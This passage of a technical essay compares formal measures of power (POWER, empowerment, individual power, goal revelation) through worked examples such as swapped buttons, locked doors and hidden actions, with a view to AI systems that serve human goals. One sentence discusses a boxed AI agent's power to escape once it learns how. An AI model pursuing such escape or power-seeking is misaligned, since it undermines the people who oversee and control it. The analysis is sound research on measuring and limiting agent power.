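$$\text{POWER}\ \ge\ \tfrac12+\tfrac16\left(2^{C}-1\right).$$

Device X's capacity of 0.322 bits guarantees it a POWER of at least 0.542. Its actual POWER is 0.583.

The inequality needs $\zeta=1$, which Heitzig and Potham's own reliability requirement rules out. With $\zeta=1$, both diners have 1 bit of individual power, the same as their empowerment. With $\zeta=2$, the diner with the surprise menus has 0 bits of individual power and still has 1 bit of empowerment. For larger values of $\zeta$, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as a modified version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for noise:

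$$\max_{p(a)}\ \left[I(A;S)-(\zeta-1)\,H(S\mid A)\right].$$

The penalty is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know the action. With $\zeta=2$, the ordinary diner scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit and the diner with the surprise menus scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits. So a defender of empowerment can break the tie without mentioning goals.

But the same change makes the disagreement about the two devices worse. With $\zeta=2$, device X scores 0.087 bits and device Y scores −0.444 bits, although Y has more POWER and more individual power. Both buttons on Y are noisy, while a user of X can avoid most of the penalty by usually pressing the button that always gives outcome 1. This raises X's score without helping a user who wants outcome 2, so penalising noise is no substitute for checking whether people get what they want.

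The inequality can also fail if the person doesn't always choose the best action. Individual power takes such mistakes into account, whereas empowerment doesn't.

The result for one choice extends easily to endpoint empowerment over several steps, if the actions are fixed in advance and the goals are the possible final states. We can treat each sequence of actions as one large action. A person who can also react along the way will do at least as well. In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham conjecture, but do not prove, that similar inequalities hold for measures that add up information over many steps, with a suitable choice of goals.

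### From goals to results

In their preprint of 4 November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power and empowerment over many steps through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose a person has one of $N$ equally likely goals, and an observer who doesn't know the goal watches the resulting sequence of states. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and that sequence, which measures how much the observer learns about what the person was trying to do.

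They prove a chain of inequalities:

$$\text{floor from individual power}\ \le\ \text{goal revelation}\ \le\ \text{directed information}\ \le\ \text{empowerment}.$$

Empowerment here is trajectory empowerment with feedback, and directed information is calculated for the way the person actually behaves.

The highest inequality is the simplest. It holds because a person who pursues goals behaves in one particular way, and empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving.

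The middle one holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the states can't contain more information about the goal than the actions pass on. When people react to what they see, this should be expressed with directed information, which counts only how actions help to predict later states. Ordinary mutual information between actions and states also counts cases where the state affects the action. Suppose that, in a world of pure noise, a person looks at a random state and then announces whether it was the one they wanted. An observer can learn about both the state and the goal from the announcement, although the person's goal had no effect on the state.

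Directed information can exceed goal revelation if people act partly at random. For example, someone who picks a random route to work every day influences which streets they pass through, but the route gives no information about their destination. The two quantities are equal if each goal always produces the same behaviour in the same circumstances.

The lowest inequality turns success into information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that no sequence of states can satisfy two goals. The observer can then guess that the person wanted whatever goal they achieved. If people usually achieve their goals, this guess is usually right. With individual power $I$, the guess is wrong with a probability of at most $e=1-2^I/N$. A standard result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain after such a guess, which gives the floor

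$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1).$$

Here $h(e)$ is the entropy of whether the guess is wrong, which happens with probability $e$. The last term covers the uncertainty about which of the other $N-1$ goals the person had if the guess is wrong. The formula applies when $I$ is at least 0, and the floor is 0 when $I$ is negative. For a given number of goals, the floor rises with individual power and reaches its maximum of $\log_2 N$ when the person can achieve any of the goals with certainty.

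The proof uses well-known inequalities and is short enough to check by hand. This helps because the work is a preprint, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that the AI model Claude did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction.

They also split the remaining uncertainty about the goal into two parts, one because different goals may lead to the same behaviour and the other because different behaviours may lead to the same results. If a hundred goals produce only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, however reliably actions produce their results. The diner with the surprise menus would choose menu A whether they wanted soup or pasta, so an observer who sees the plate learns only 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify their favourite among the four dishes.

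### How the two results fit together

Heitzig and Potham's result puts individual power above empowerment, while the chain puts a quantity calculated from individual power below it. There is no conflict, because the floor $B$ is never larger than individual power itself. Where both results apply, empowerment must lie between them:

$$B\ \le\ \text{empowerment}\ \le\ I.$$

For the two devices with $\zeta=1$, the values in bits are as follows.

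| | Device X | Device Y |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power | 0.189 | 0.278 |
| Goal revelation | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| Directed information | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| Empowerment | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| Individual power | 0.585 | 0.678 |

Each column is in the right order, but which device is better depends on the row. The user of Y gets what they want more often, while the results on X reveal more about what the user wanted. The inequalities limit how far apart the quantities can be on one device, but the ranking of two devices can still depend on which quantity is used.

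The range they allow can be wide. For example, a machine could offer the same four dishes as the surprise menus, with a button for each. A button delivers its own dish half the time and otherwise one of the other three at random. With either system, a person who wants a particular dish can get it half the time, so individual power is the same for every value of $\zeta$. With $\zeta=1$ it is 1 bit, and empowerment must be between 0.208 bits and 1 bit. The surprise menus have the highest empowerment allowed, and the machine has the lowest.

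POWER, like empowerment, is higher for the surprise menus, at 0.617 compared with 0.600 for the machine. Someone who likes both soup and pasta can choose menu A and be sure of getting something they like, while the machine's mistakes can bring any of the other dishes. Individual power is the same for both systems if each goal is a single dish, so it doesn't capture this difference.

### A simulation with random worlds

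To investigate how often the measures disagree outside examples designed to separate them, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose once among eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities. The goals were the five outcomes, the person always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal, and $\zeta$ was 1.

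The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, which is above empowerment, as Heitzig and Potham's result requires.

An observer would need 2.32 bits to identify one of five equally likely goals, and most of that uncertainty remained. Noise accounted for 1.687 bits of this on average. Another 0.138 bits came from different goals leading to the same action, which happened in about a third of the states.

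The best state by goal revelation was also the best by empowerment in 57.8 per cent of environments, and the best by the floor in 41.8 per cent. Because the floor always rises with individual power here, goal revelation and individual power also agreed on the best state in 41.8 per cent of environments. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the agreement sound weaker than it is when they compare these rates to a coin flip.

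When the measures ranked different states first, the top state on one was usually near the top on the other. The state with the most goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Empowerment and the floor put about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order. Agreement was weaker in environments with more outcomes and actions, and stronger when each action had a more predictable result.

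These conditions favoured agreement. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal, so all influence over outcomes was useful to someone. Noise often gave people the wrong outcome, but none of the worlds had swapped controls, which would make trying for one goal work towards another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct one world in which empowerment is high although goal revelation is zero and people can achieve none of their goals. In another, goal revelation is high but people still achieve none of their goals. The simulation didn't include POWER, so it shows how often empowerment agrees with one goal-based measure in small, noisy worlds, but not how often it agrees with POWER.

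## Which goals should a measure of power count?

Unlike the people in those simulated worlds, real people can influence many things that nobody cares about. Someone tidying a room affects where specks of dust end up, but wants the room clean and doesn't mind where each speck goes. The world that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built to separate empowerment from achieving goals relies on this kind of influence.

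### Four doors and seven switches

A person stands in a hall with a board of seven switches and four doors, each leading to a different room. The person wants to get into one particular room, and nobody's goals involve the switches. At every step, the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait. A machine can either free the switches and lock the doors, or freeze the switches and unlock the doors. Anyone who enters a room stays there.

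With the switches free, the person can flip one of the seven switches or leave them all alone, which gives eight distinguishable options at each step. Over three steps, this gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of trajectory empowerment. With the doors unlocked, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or wait throughout. This gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

| Over three steps | Switches free, doors locked | Doors unlocked, switches frozen |
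|---|---|---|
| Trajectory empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Endpoint empowerment | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the room one wants | 0 | 1 |

Endpoint empowerment ranks the two settings the same way, so the problem doesn't come from counting whole histories. In three steps the person can flip up to three switches, leaving the board in any of 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 arrangements, which is 6 bits.

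With $N$ rooms, $m$ switches and $T$ steps, trajectory empowerment is $T\log_2(m+1)$ when the switches are free and $\log_2(NT+1)$ when the doors are unlocked. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if there are more switches than rooms, free switches give more empowerment than unlocked doors for any number of steps. The gap grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider the possibility that free switches might have some use, since the person could use them to signal which room they want. An observer who understood the signal would learn at most 2 bits, enough to identify one of four rooms, but the door would still be locked.

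### Leaving the switches out of the sensor

Defenders of empowerment can reply that the calculation used the wrong sensor. If the sensor shows only where the person is, its reading never changes while the doors are locked, so empowerment is 0. With the doors unlocked, empowerment is still 3.70 bits, so it now correctly ranks having the doors unlocked above having them locked. Salge and colleagues likewise suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

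This is a good reply, and it requires less information than a reward function. The designer has to say that the rooms matter and the switches don't, but not which room anybody wants or how much they want it. The designer can also give partial credit by using a noisy sensor. If the sensor misreads a switch one time in ten, a person who can set that switch once gets 0.531 bits for it instead of 1.

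However, the designer now needs to know something about people's goals. Empowerment gives the right answer here because someone chose what the sensor should leave out. Even the location sensor records too much, because it distinguishes between entering a room at the first step and entering it at the third, which nobody in the example cares about. A designer who knows this can choose to read the sensor only at the end, which lowers empowerment to 2.32 bits, for five possible final locations (the four rooms and the hall).

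### Empowerment with a task attached

Another reply is to put a goal into the formula. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measure how much influence an agent keeps while it performs a given task well enough:

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\left[Q(s,A_1,\dots,A_n)\right]\ \ge\ \bar Q.$$

$Q$ is the total reward that the agent can expect if it carries out a sequence of actions and then acts optimally. The threshold $\bar Q$ is the minimum average $Q$ that the agent must achieve. Catenacci Volpi and Polani compute empowerment under this constraint with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, adding a factor that makes sequences with more reward more likely. A parameter $\mu$ controls the factor's strength. At $\mu=0$ the result is ordinary empowerment, and at very high values the agent uses only the best sequences for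 the task.

They tested the measure on a nine-by-nine grid with walls, where an agent had to reach a goal and one move in five went sideways. With $\mu=0$, two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits, and the action sequences that achieved it earned 1.78 less reward on average than the best possible. Both numbers fell towards zero as $\mu$ rose. With $\mu=128$, empowerment was close to 0 in most cells because so few sequences were good enough. In a few cells it stayed at about 0.4 bits because the agent could approach the goal equally well in more than one way.

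An agent that values empowerment too highly may never finish its task. In another grid, the short way to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. The agent stopped at the entrance with $\mu=0.03$, stopped one cell inside with $\mu=0.04$, and went all the way through with $\mu=0.17$.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that keeping some empowerment is still worthwhile if goals can change. They compared an agent that took the shortest route through a tunnel with one that took a longer, more open route around it, and moved the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent on the open route did no worse after the change and perhaps slightly better. But they counted reward only after the goal moved, so the comparison leaves out the reward an agent loses by taking the longer route when its goal stays the same.

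For someone who wants to reach room 2, goal-directed empowerment correctly rules out the setting with all the doors locked, because no behaviour there meets a threshold that requires reaching the room. But if the machine could also free the switches and unlock only the door to room 2, a person who must be in room 2 after three steps would need one step to enter and could spend the other two on the switches. They could finish with any of 29 switch arrangements, for a score of 4.86 bits. With all four doors unlocked and the switches frozen, the only acceptable final state is room 2 with the switches unchanged, so the score is 0 bits.

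Yet someone who might later want to enter any of the rooms is much better off with all the doors unlocked. Goal-directed empowerment measures how much influence one known task leaves an agent, and that influence still includes the switches. To cover a range of goals, we would have to repeat the calculation for many tasks and combine the results, and we would still have to decide which tasks to include.

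### Independent rewards count the switches too

POWER averages over goals, but it still has the problem when rewards are IID. In a simpler version, the person makes one permanent choice. One setting of the machine offers eight arrangements of the switches, and the other offers four rooms.

| | Eight switch arrangements | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, everything sensed | 3 bits | 2 bits |
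| Empowerment, only the place sensed | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER, separate random reward for every outcome | 8/9 | 4/5 |
| POWER, random rewards that depend only on the place | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Individual power, one goal for each outcome | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Individual power, one goal for each place | 0 bits | 2 bits |

All three measures favour the switches if every outcome counts separately, and all three favour the rooms if only the place counts. The goal-based measures therefore do better in the original example because their goal family contains the right goals, since averaging over goals doesn't help by itself.

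Using IID rewards means assuming that every difference recorded in the model matters as much as any other, though they are often presented as a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. The original three-step world has 640 states (five places times 128 switch arrangements), and an IID distribution gives each one its own random reward. Knowing how much somebody likes room 2 with the first switch on would tell us nothing about how much they like room 2 with the first switch off. Describing the world in more detail, by including another working switch, can therefore raise POWER without giving the person anything they want.

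Heitzig and Potham require their goal family to cover every state, but this doesn't determine which goals to count either. Their framework allows the goal "the person is in the hall", which covers all 128 arrangements of the switches. A family with one goal for each arrangement also meets the requirement.

### How far can the choice of rewards change the ranking?

It can reverse it completely. Compare a dead end with the free pair of rooms, here called A and B. Suppose exactly one of the three states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If the rewarded state is the dead end with probability $p$, then

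$$\text{POWER of the dead end}=p,\qquad \text{POWER of the free pair}=1-p.$$

If each state is equally likely to be the rewarded one, the free pair has twice as much POWER as the dead end. They have equal POWER at $p=1/2$. At $p=1$, the dead end has the maximum POWER, 1, and the free pair has 0.

Turner and colleagues point this out themselves and ask in what sense a dead end then has "less POWER". The arithmetic is correct, because an agent that only wants to stay where it is, and can't be moved, will get everything it wants. But by the same calculation, a prisoner whose only wish is to stay in prison would have maximum POWER, and considering a range of goals was meant to avoid such results.

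### Letting the rearrangements vote

Turner and colleagues answer this question by considering a reward distribution together with all its rearrangements, which keep the same rewards but swap which states get them. They call the full collection the distribution's orbit. They compare two states by what they describe as a vote, counting how many members of the orbit give each state strictly more POWER than the other.

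For example, the values 1, 0.6 and 0 of a single reward function can be assigned to the dead end and the two rooms in six ways. The POWER of the dead end is its own reward, and the POWER of the free pair is the larger of the two room rewards.

| Dead end | Room A | Room B | State with more POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Dead end |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | Dead end |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Free pair |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Free pair |
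| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Free pair |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Free pair |

The free pair gets four votes and the dead end gets two. Swapping the rewards of the dead end and room A shows why the free pair can never get fewer votes. Whenever the dead end has more POWER, its reward is larger than that of either room. After the swap, room A has that large reward, so the free pair has more POWER. Each vote for the dead end becomes a different vote for the free pair, so the free pair gets at least as many votes.

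The same argument works for any bounded reward distribution, and for any two states where the options of one contain a copy of the other's non-dominated options. IID distributions are a special case because rearranging independent draws from the same distribution doesn't change their joint distribution. The orbit therefore has only one member, and the result about most members of the orbit becomes an inequality for that one distribution.

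These majorities hold for two states at a time. Turner and colleagues note that the members of an orbit that put one pair of states in the expected order may differ from those that do so for another pair. If we also compare the home state, with its round trip, the expected order is the dead end, then the home state, then the free pair. When just one of the five states involved has a reward, only two of the five rearrangements put all three in that order, even if we allow ties.

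### Should every rearrangement get one vote?

The vote gives every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely to occur than others, and that designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function instead of picking one at random.

The switch example shows how much the choice of goals matters. The one-choice version has twelve outcomes, made up of eight switch arrangements and four rooms. If someone wants only room 2, moving that reward to each outcome in turn gives twelve possible goals. Eight of them favor the switches and four favor the rooms, so the switches come out ahead even though nobody in the example has any of those eight goals.

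Someone who knows nothing about people's goals might still prefer equal votes to any other rule, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides up the world, even if the machine and the people using it stay the same. If the model treats all eight switch arrangements as one outcome, "still in the hall", there are five rearrangements and the rooms win by four votes to one.

The vote is most useful for checking whether an intuition about POWER depends on a few unusual goals. It shows that a dead end can beat the free pair only if the rewards happen to favour it. To say which state gives a particular kind of agent more POWER, we still need to know something about what such agents want.

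### Two cars and a train

Goals also determine whether two options count as different. Suppose one traveller can go to work in a red car or an otherwise identical blue car, and another can take the blue car or the train. If nobody cares about the colour of a car, the first traveller gains nothing from being able to choose between the two cars.

If the reward distribution reflects this, the two cars always have the same reward. Having a choice no longer raises the first traveller's expected reward, so their POWER falls to 1/2, the same as at a dead end. Capacity is still 1 bit, because an observer can tell which car the traveller took.

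| | Red car or blue car | Train or blue car | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, colour sensed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment, colour not sensed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| POWER, IID rewards | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| POWER, cars share a reward | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

POWER with IID rewards and empowerment with a colour sensor both count options that differ only in colour as distinct. Giving those options the same reward corrects POWER, and using a colour-blind sensor corrects empowerment. Individual power involves the same choice, because "go by car" can count as one goal or as two, one for each colour.

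Most options are neither duplicates nor completely unrelated. Suppose two outcomes have the same reward with probability $c$ and independent rewards otherwise. Then a choice between them has

$$\text{POWER}=\frac23-\frac c6.$$

This falls from 0.667 for unrelated outcomes to 0.517 at $c=0.9$ and 0.5 for perfect duplicates. A reward distribution can therefore describe how similar two options are, while empowerment with a perfect sensor is 1 bit in every case. But somebody has to specify the similarities. The hall with seven switches has 640 states and 204,480 pairs of states, so in practice they need a simple rule, such as making rewards depend only on the place.

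Rearranging the rewards destroys this information. If two of the three ways to travel share a reward, there are three possible pairs. When the two cars share it, the traveller with the train has more POWER. When the train and the blue car share it, the traveller with two cars has more. When the train and the red car share it, the travellers tie. The vote is therefore one to one and can't show that a car and a train offer more than two identical cars.

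### Counting options in economics

Economists who study freedom of choice have had much the same dispute. They compare menus, or sets of options from which a person will pick one. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, published in 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
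- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is by number of options. A menu with only $x$ ties with a menu with only $y$, so by the last condition they still tie after both gain $z$. Replacing options one at a time in this way shows that all menus of the same size tie. The second condition, followed by more additions, then puts larger menus above smaller ones.

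When an agent makes one permanent choice and the outcome doesn't depend on chance, three measures rank states by this rule: empowerment with a perfect sensor, POWER with IID rewards, and individual power with one goal for each outcome.

Pattanaik and Xu knew that near-duplicates cause trouble, and the example of the cars and the train is theirs. Under their first condition, travelling only by red car and travelling only by train offer the same freedom. Under the last condition, adding the blue car to both menus keeps them equal, so two cars offer as much freedom as a car and a train. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to give up one of the conditions, and the last is the obvious candidate, because whether an extra option adds freedom depends on what is already on the menu.

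### Options that differ in worth

Amartya Sen objected that counting options leaves out how good they are. In *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991), he argued that it would be odd to say that a person choosing among three terrible options has as much freedom as one choosing among three excellent ones. He held that we can't judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering what people have reason to want.

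A reward distribution can reflect how good the options are. Suppose the rewards of excellent options are random numbers between 0.5 and 1, and the rewards of terrible options are random numbers between 0 and 0.5. A choice among three excellent options then has a POWER of 0.875, and a choice among three terrible ones has 0.375. Empowerment is 1.58 bits in both cases.

But with these rewards, a person whose only option is excellent has a POWER of 0.75, twice as much as the person who can choose among three terrible options. POWER may plausibly measure how well their lives will go, but it is hard to accept as a measure of power, because the person with one option can't influence anything.

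We could remove this effect by subtracting what an agent could expect if it had to choose before learning its goal. The person with one option then scores 0. Choosing among three excellent options scores 0.875 − 0.75 = 0.125, and choosing among three terrible ones scores 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. This is the tie that Sen objected to. So a measure of this kind either includes some of the quality of life people would have without any influence, or gives terrible and excellent choices the same score.

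Heitzig and Potham say that their measure, individual power, was inspired by Sen's capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. Yet individual power treats all goals alike, so for outcomes that a person is sure to attain, it depends only on how many there are. Sen criticised this kind of counting. Heitzig and Potham treat goals alike for practical reasons. They don't want an AI system to decide which goals are worth having, and they note that compiling a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult. In their framework, a judgement about what matters can enter only through the choice of goal family.

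### Averaging over future tastes

David Kreps had already related flexibility to goals in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He considered someone who chooses a menu now and picks an option from it later, as people do when they book a restaurant. He assumed that this person never ranks a larger menu below a smaller one that it contains. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu makes no difference to the person, then adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

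Kreps proved that a ranking of finitely many options has these properties exactly when somebody could have produced it by considering a list of possible future tastes. The value of a menu $M$ is then

$$V(M)=\sum_{t}\ \max_{x\in M}U(x,t),$$

where $t$ runs over the tastes and $U(x,t)$ is the value of option $x$ under taste $t$, with the likelihood of the taste already included. For each taste the person takes the best available option, and the total covers all the tastes. This has the same form as average optimal value, with tastes in place of reward functions.

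POWER derives a ranking from a distribution over goals. Kreps's theorem instead starts with a ranking and shows that suitable tastes exist, so it applies even to rankings defined without reference to goals. For example, ranking menus by their number of options meets both of his conditions. One list of tastes that produces this ranking has a separate taste for each option, under which the person wants only that option. The sum over these tastes is then the number of options on the menu.

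So ranking menus by counting their options treats them as if no option could substitute for another. When choices are permanent and chance plays no part, ranking menus by empowerment with a perfect sensor does the same. Using a colour-blind sensor amounts to using a different list, in which everyone is indifferent between the two cars.

This translation doesn't work for choices with uncertain results. Device X has one button that always works and one that tosses a coin, while device Y's buttons each work 80 per cent of the time. X has more empowerment than Y, but less POWER with IID rewards. Could some other distribution over rewards for the two outcomes make POWER rank such devices in the same order as empowerment?

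Suppose some distribution of rewards over these outcomes made POWER rank the devices as empowerment does. It would also have to give X the same POWER as a mirror image of X with the outcomes swapped, because those two devices have equal empowerment. This is possible only if the average gain from getting outcome 1 when the person prefers it equals the average gain from getting outcome 2 when they prefer that. Then POWER depends only on how far the buttons can shift the chance of an outcome, which is 0.5 on X and 0.6 on Y. Y therefore can't have less POWER than X, although it has less empowerment. So no distribution of rewards over these outcomes reproduces the ranking by empowerment, and defenders of empowerment can't describe it here as an average over unknown tastes.

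Kreps's theorem also doesn't determine which tastes to use, because different lists can produce the same ranking. For example, uniform IID rewards and a single reward placed at random both rank menus by size. To compare menus of the same size, we need information about goals from another source.

Heitzig and Potham suggest using large language models, which encode a great deal about what people generally want. An AI system could build a goal family from this information without collecting data on the person it is dealing with. The family should leave out most goals that are just arrangements of seven meaningless switches, but it could also leave out unusual goals that the person really has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a different goal family gives different numbers, and their results don't cover goals outside the family.

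## Does an agent have power that it does not know how to use?

POWER is based on the best policy that exists, whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this weakness of their measure with a lottery. Some ticket wins, so any buyer would win by following the policy of choosing that ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

Both measures can give odd results. Suppose a shop has a million scratch cards, exactly one of which will win, and a customer has to take one. The rewards for winning and losing are IID. If the company picks the winner before the sale, one card wins and the others lose, so the customer's POWER is 2/3 and the capacity is 1 bit. If the company picks the winner after the sale, every card has the same one-in-a-million chance, so POWER is 1/2 and the capacity is 0. The timing changes both measures, even though the customer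 is equally likely to win in both cases.

We could avoid this by leaving the winning card's position out of the state. Every card in the rack would then have a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the two cases would get the same scores. But the model would describe what the customer knows as well as what the shop contains, and we would have to change it if somebody told the customer where the card was.

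### Two useful actions among too many to try

Turner and colleagues construct a small world with the same problem. An agent first goes left or right. If it goes left, half of its actions lead to outcome 1 and the other half to outcome 2. If it goes right, one action leads to outcome 3, another leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. Every outcome is permanent. The agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, which is a one followed by ten billion zeros.

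An agent that practises in a simulator by acting at random will soon learn to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find the two actions that lead to outcomes 3 and 4.

The right-hand state has a POWER of 3/4, because an optimal agent there can get the best of three outcomes. The left-hand state offers two outcomes and has a POWER of 2/3. But an agent that can't find the hidden actions always gets outcome 5 on the right, which is worth 1/2 on average. On the left it can still choose between two outcomes, so it does better there even though POWER is lower.

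Endpoint empowerment is also higher in the right-hand state, at $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, against 1 bit on the left. Capacity is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including one that uses each of the two hidden actions a third of the time. So this case counts against both measures. Taking this maximum gave the sensible answer for Jung and colleagues' agent with 100 actions, only one of which led somewhere different, but that answer assumed the agent knew which action it was.

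A combination lock is a more ordinary example. The owner of a safe and a burglar can turn the same dial to the same 10,000 combinations, so they have the same capacity and POWER. A burglar who tries one combination every three seconds for an hour has a 12 per cent chance of opening the safe. If the only outcomes are an open or a closed safe, the burglar's average over IID goals is 0.52, compared with 0.667 for the owner. The lock protects the safe only because the burglar doesn't know the combination, and neither measure reflects this.

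### POWER for an agent with limits

Turner and colleagues respond by defining POWER relative to what an agent can do. They represent its abilities with a function called pol, which takes a goal and a discount rate and returns a policy. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows for that goal. For a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, the definition is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right].$$

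Here $s'$ is the state the agent reaches after its first action, and $V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}$ is the value, under reward function $R$, of the policy that pol returns. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this definition gives ordinary POWER.

The table shows the results of applying the definition to the world with the hidden actions, assuming a fully patient agent and IID rewards. The partly informed agent knows everything except how to reach outcomes 3 and 4.

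| | At the start | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Partly informed agent | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimal agent | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At the start, the partly informed agent can choose the best of outcomes 1, 2 and 5, while the optimal agent can choose the best of all five. The random agent acts the same way whatever its goal is, so it gets the average reward everywhere.

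Under this relative definition, an agent can gain power by learning, even if nothing else in the world changes. This gives a different answer to Rob Miles's question about an agent shut in a box, because escape counts as part of the agent's power only once the agent has worked out how to escape.

The relative version can also fall below 1/2, the score of an agent with no influence. This happens if the agent's actions tend to bring about what it doesn't want.

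### Swapped buttons

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case in which a person's actions always have the wrong effect. Suppose a device has two buttons, one for outcome A and one for outcome B. Each button works nine times in ten, and when the device fails, it fails in the same way whichever button the person pressed. Somebody then swaps the wires, and the person, who hasn't noticed, keeps pressing the button that used to produce the outcome they want.

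The person's capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, because pressing for A can only produce B or a failure. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap and sees outcome B can conclude that the person wanted A.

Capacity is also 0.9 bits before and after the swap. The person's actual presses send 0.9 bits in both cases too, so measuring actual influence instead of capacity wouldn't detect the problem either. An optimal agent's POWER doesn't change, because the agent would press the other button. With IID rewards for A, B and failure, its POWER is 0.65 on both devices.

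| | Correct wiring | Swapped, person unaware | Swapped, person has adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| POWER, optimal agent | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| POWER relative to the person's behaviour | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Capability for each goal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Empowerment and goal-based measures therefore give different results for swapped controls only if we hold the person's behaviour fixed. Ordinary POWER gives the same result as empowerment, so swapped controls are no reason to prefer it. The advantage of goal-based measures is that we can calculate them for a person who hasn't adapted to the swap. Mutual information stays the same when we relabel the goals, even for fixed behaviour, so we can't use it to tell whether people get what they want.

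Ignoring the labels is right for some purposes. An artificial agent that learns a set of skills can call any of them "skill 1", and swapping the names makes no difference. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that swapping them does matter when the labels are a person's goals and a machine is supposed to serve those goals.

How much the swap hinders the person depends on how quickly they learn. If the buttons never fail and the person can press again, they reach their goal one step late if they notice the swap after one press. If the first outcome is permanent, noticing the swap after that press doesn't help.

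Hidden actions are a much harder version of the same problem, because no agent has enough time to find them. In both cases, ordinary POWER and empowerment treat the agent's learning as already complete.

### Looking for noisy commands

The problem of swapped buttons arises in practice with assistive interfaces, which turn a user's signals into actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) for the observation that randomly permuting the key bindings leaves the mutual information between the user's command and the next state unchanged. Training an interface only to maximise that information therefore does not favour sensible key bindings over scrambled ones.

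To address this, Reddy and colleagues add the mutual information between the current state and the user's command to the objective. They assume that users give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. An observer could then infer less about the command from the state, so the mutual information would fall.

For example, suppose a cursor is equally likely to be to the left or the right of its target, and the user has a key for each direction. If the user always presses one key when the cursor is on the left and the other when it is on the right, the mutual information between state and command is 1 bit. If confusing keys make the user press the other key 30% of the time, it falls to 0.119 bits, so maximizing this information favors an interface without confusing keys.

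But the remedy detects inconsistency, and people can be consistently wrong. A user who confidently keeps pressing the old key after a swap still gives 1 bit, although every press moves the cursor away from the target. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to measure capability, which falls under a permutation even if we don't assume that users become noisier. But we must then assume which keys people will press after the change. If we assume that they adapt at once, their capability doesn't fall.

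### Modelling how people behave

Individual power always depends on a model of the person's behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in each state for every goal.

Heitzig and Potham leave the choice of model open but describe one possibility. With probability $\nu$, the person follows a habit or a social norm, written $\pi^0$. Otherwise they choose deliberately but make mistakes:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\nu\,\pi^0(a\mid s,g)+(1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,g,a')}}.$$

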